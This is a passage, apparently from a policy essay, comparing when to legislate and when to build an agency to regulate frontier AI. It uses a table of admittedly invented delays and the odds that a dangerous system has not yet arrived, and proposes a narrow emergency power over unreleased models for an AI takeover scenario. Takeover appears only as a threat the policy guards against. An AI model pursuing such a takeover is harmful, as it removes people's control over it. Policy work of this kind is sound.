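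| Situation | Choice | Rule in force after | Chance the system has not arrived, at 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators can act now | Pass the law and hire staff under it | 2 years | 64% |
| Legislators can act now | Build the agency, then legislate | 5 years | 33% |
| No window for three years | Build the agency while waiting | 4 years | 41% |
| No window for three years | Start hiring after the law passes | 6 years | 26% |

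Although these delays are also invented, they illustrate the downside of Britain's approach if a frontier AI bill could have passed in 2023. But where legislators are deadlocked, building an agency uses time that would otherwise be lost. A government that can legislate now could pass the law and build the agency at the same time, by funding the staff in that law and delaying only the duties that depend on them.

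A government could also pass a law granting a narrow emergency power before the detailed rules are ready. The TSA's pipeline directives showed that such a law can be useful long after the politics that produced it have changed. For the takeover case, the power would have to cover unreleased models and developers' internal use of AI, and the government would need to know when to use it. That might take a few dozen people with access to developers' systems, and the government could assemble that team much sooner than an agency the size of CISA.
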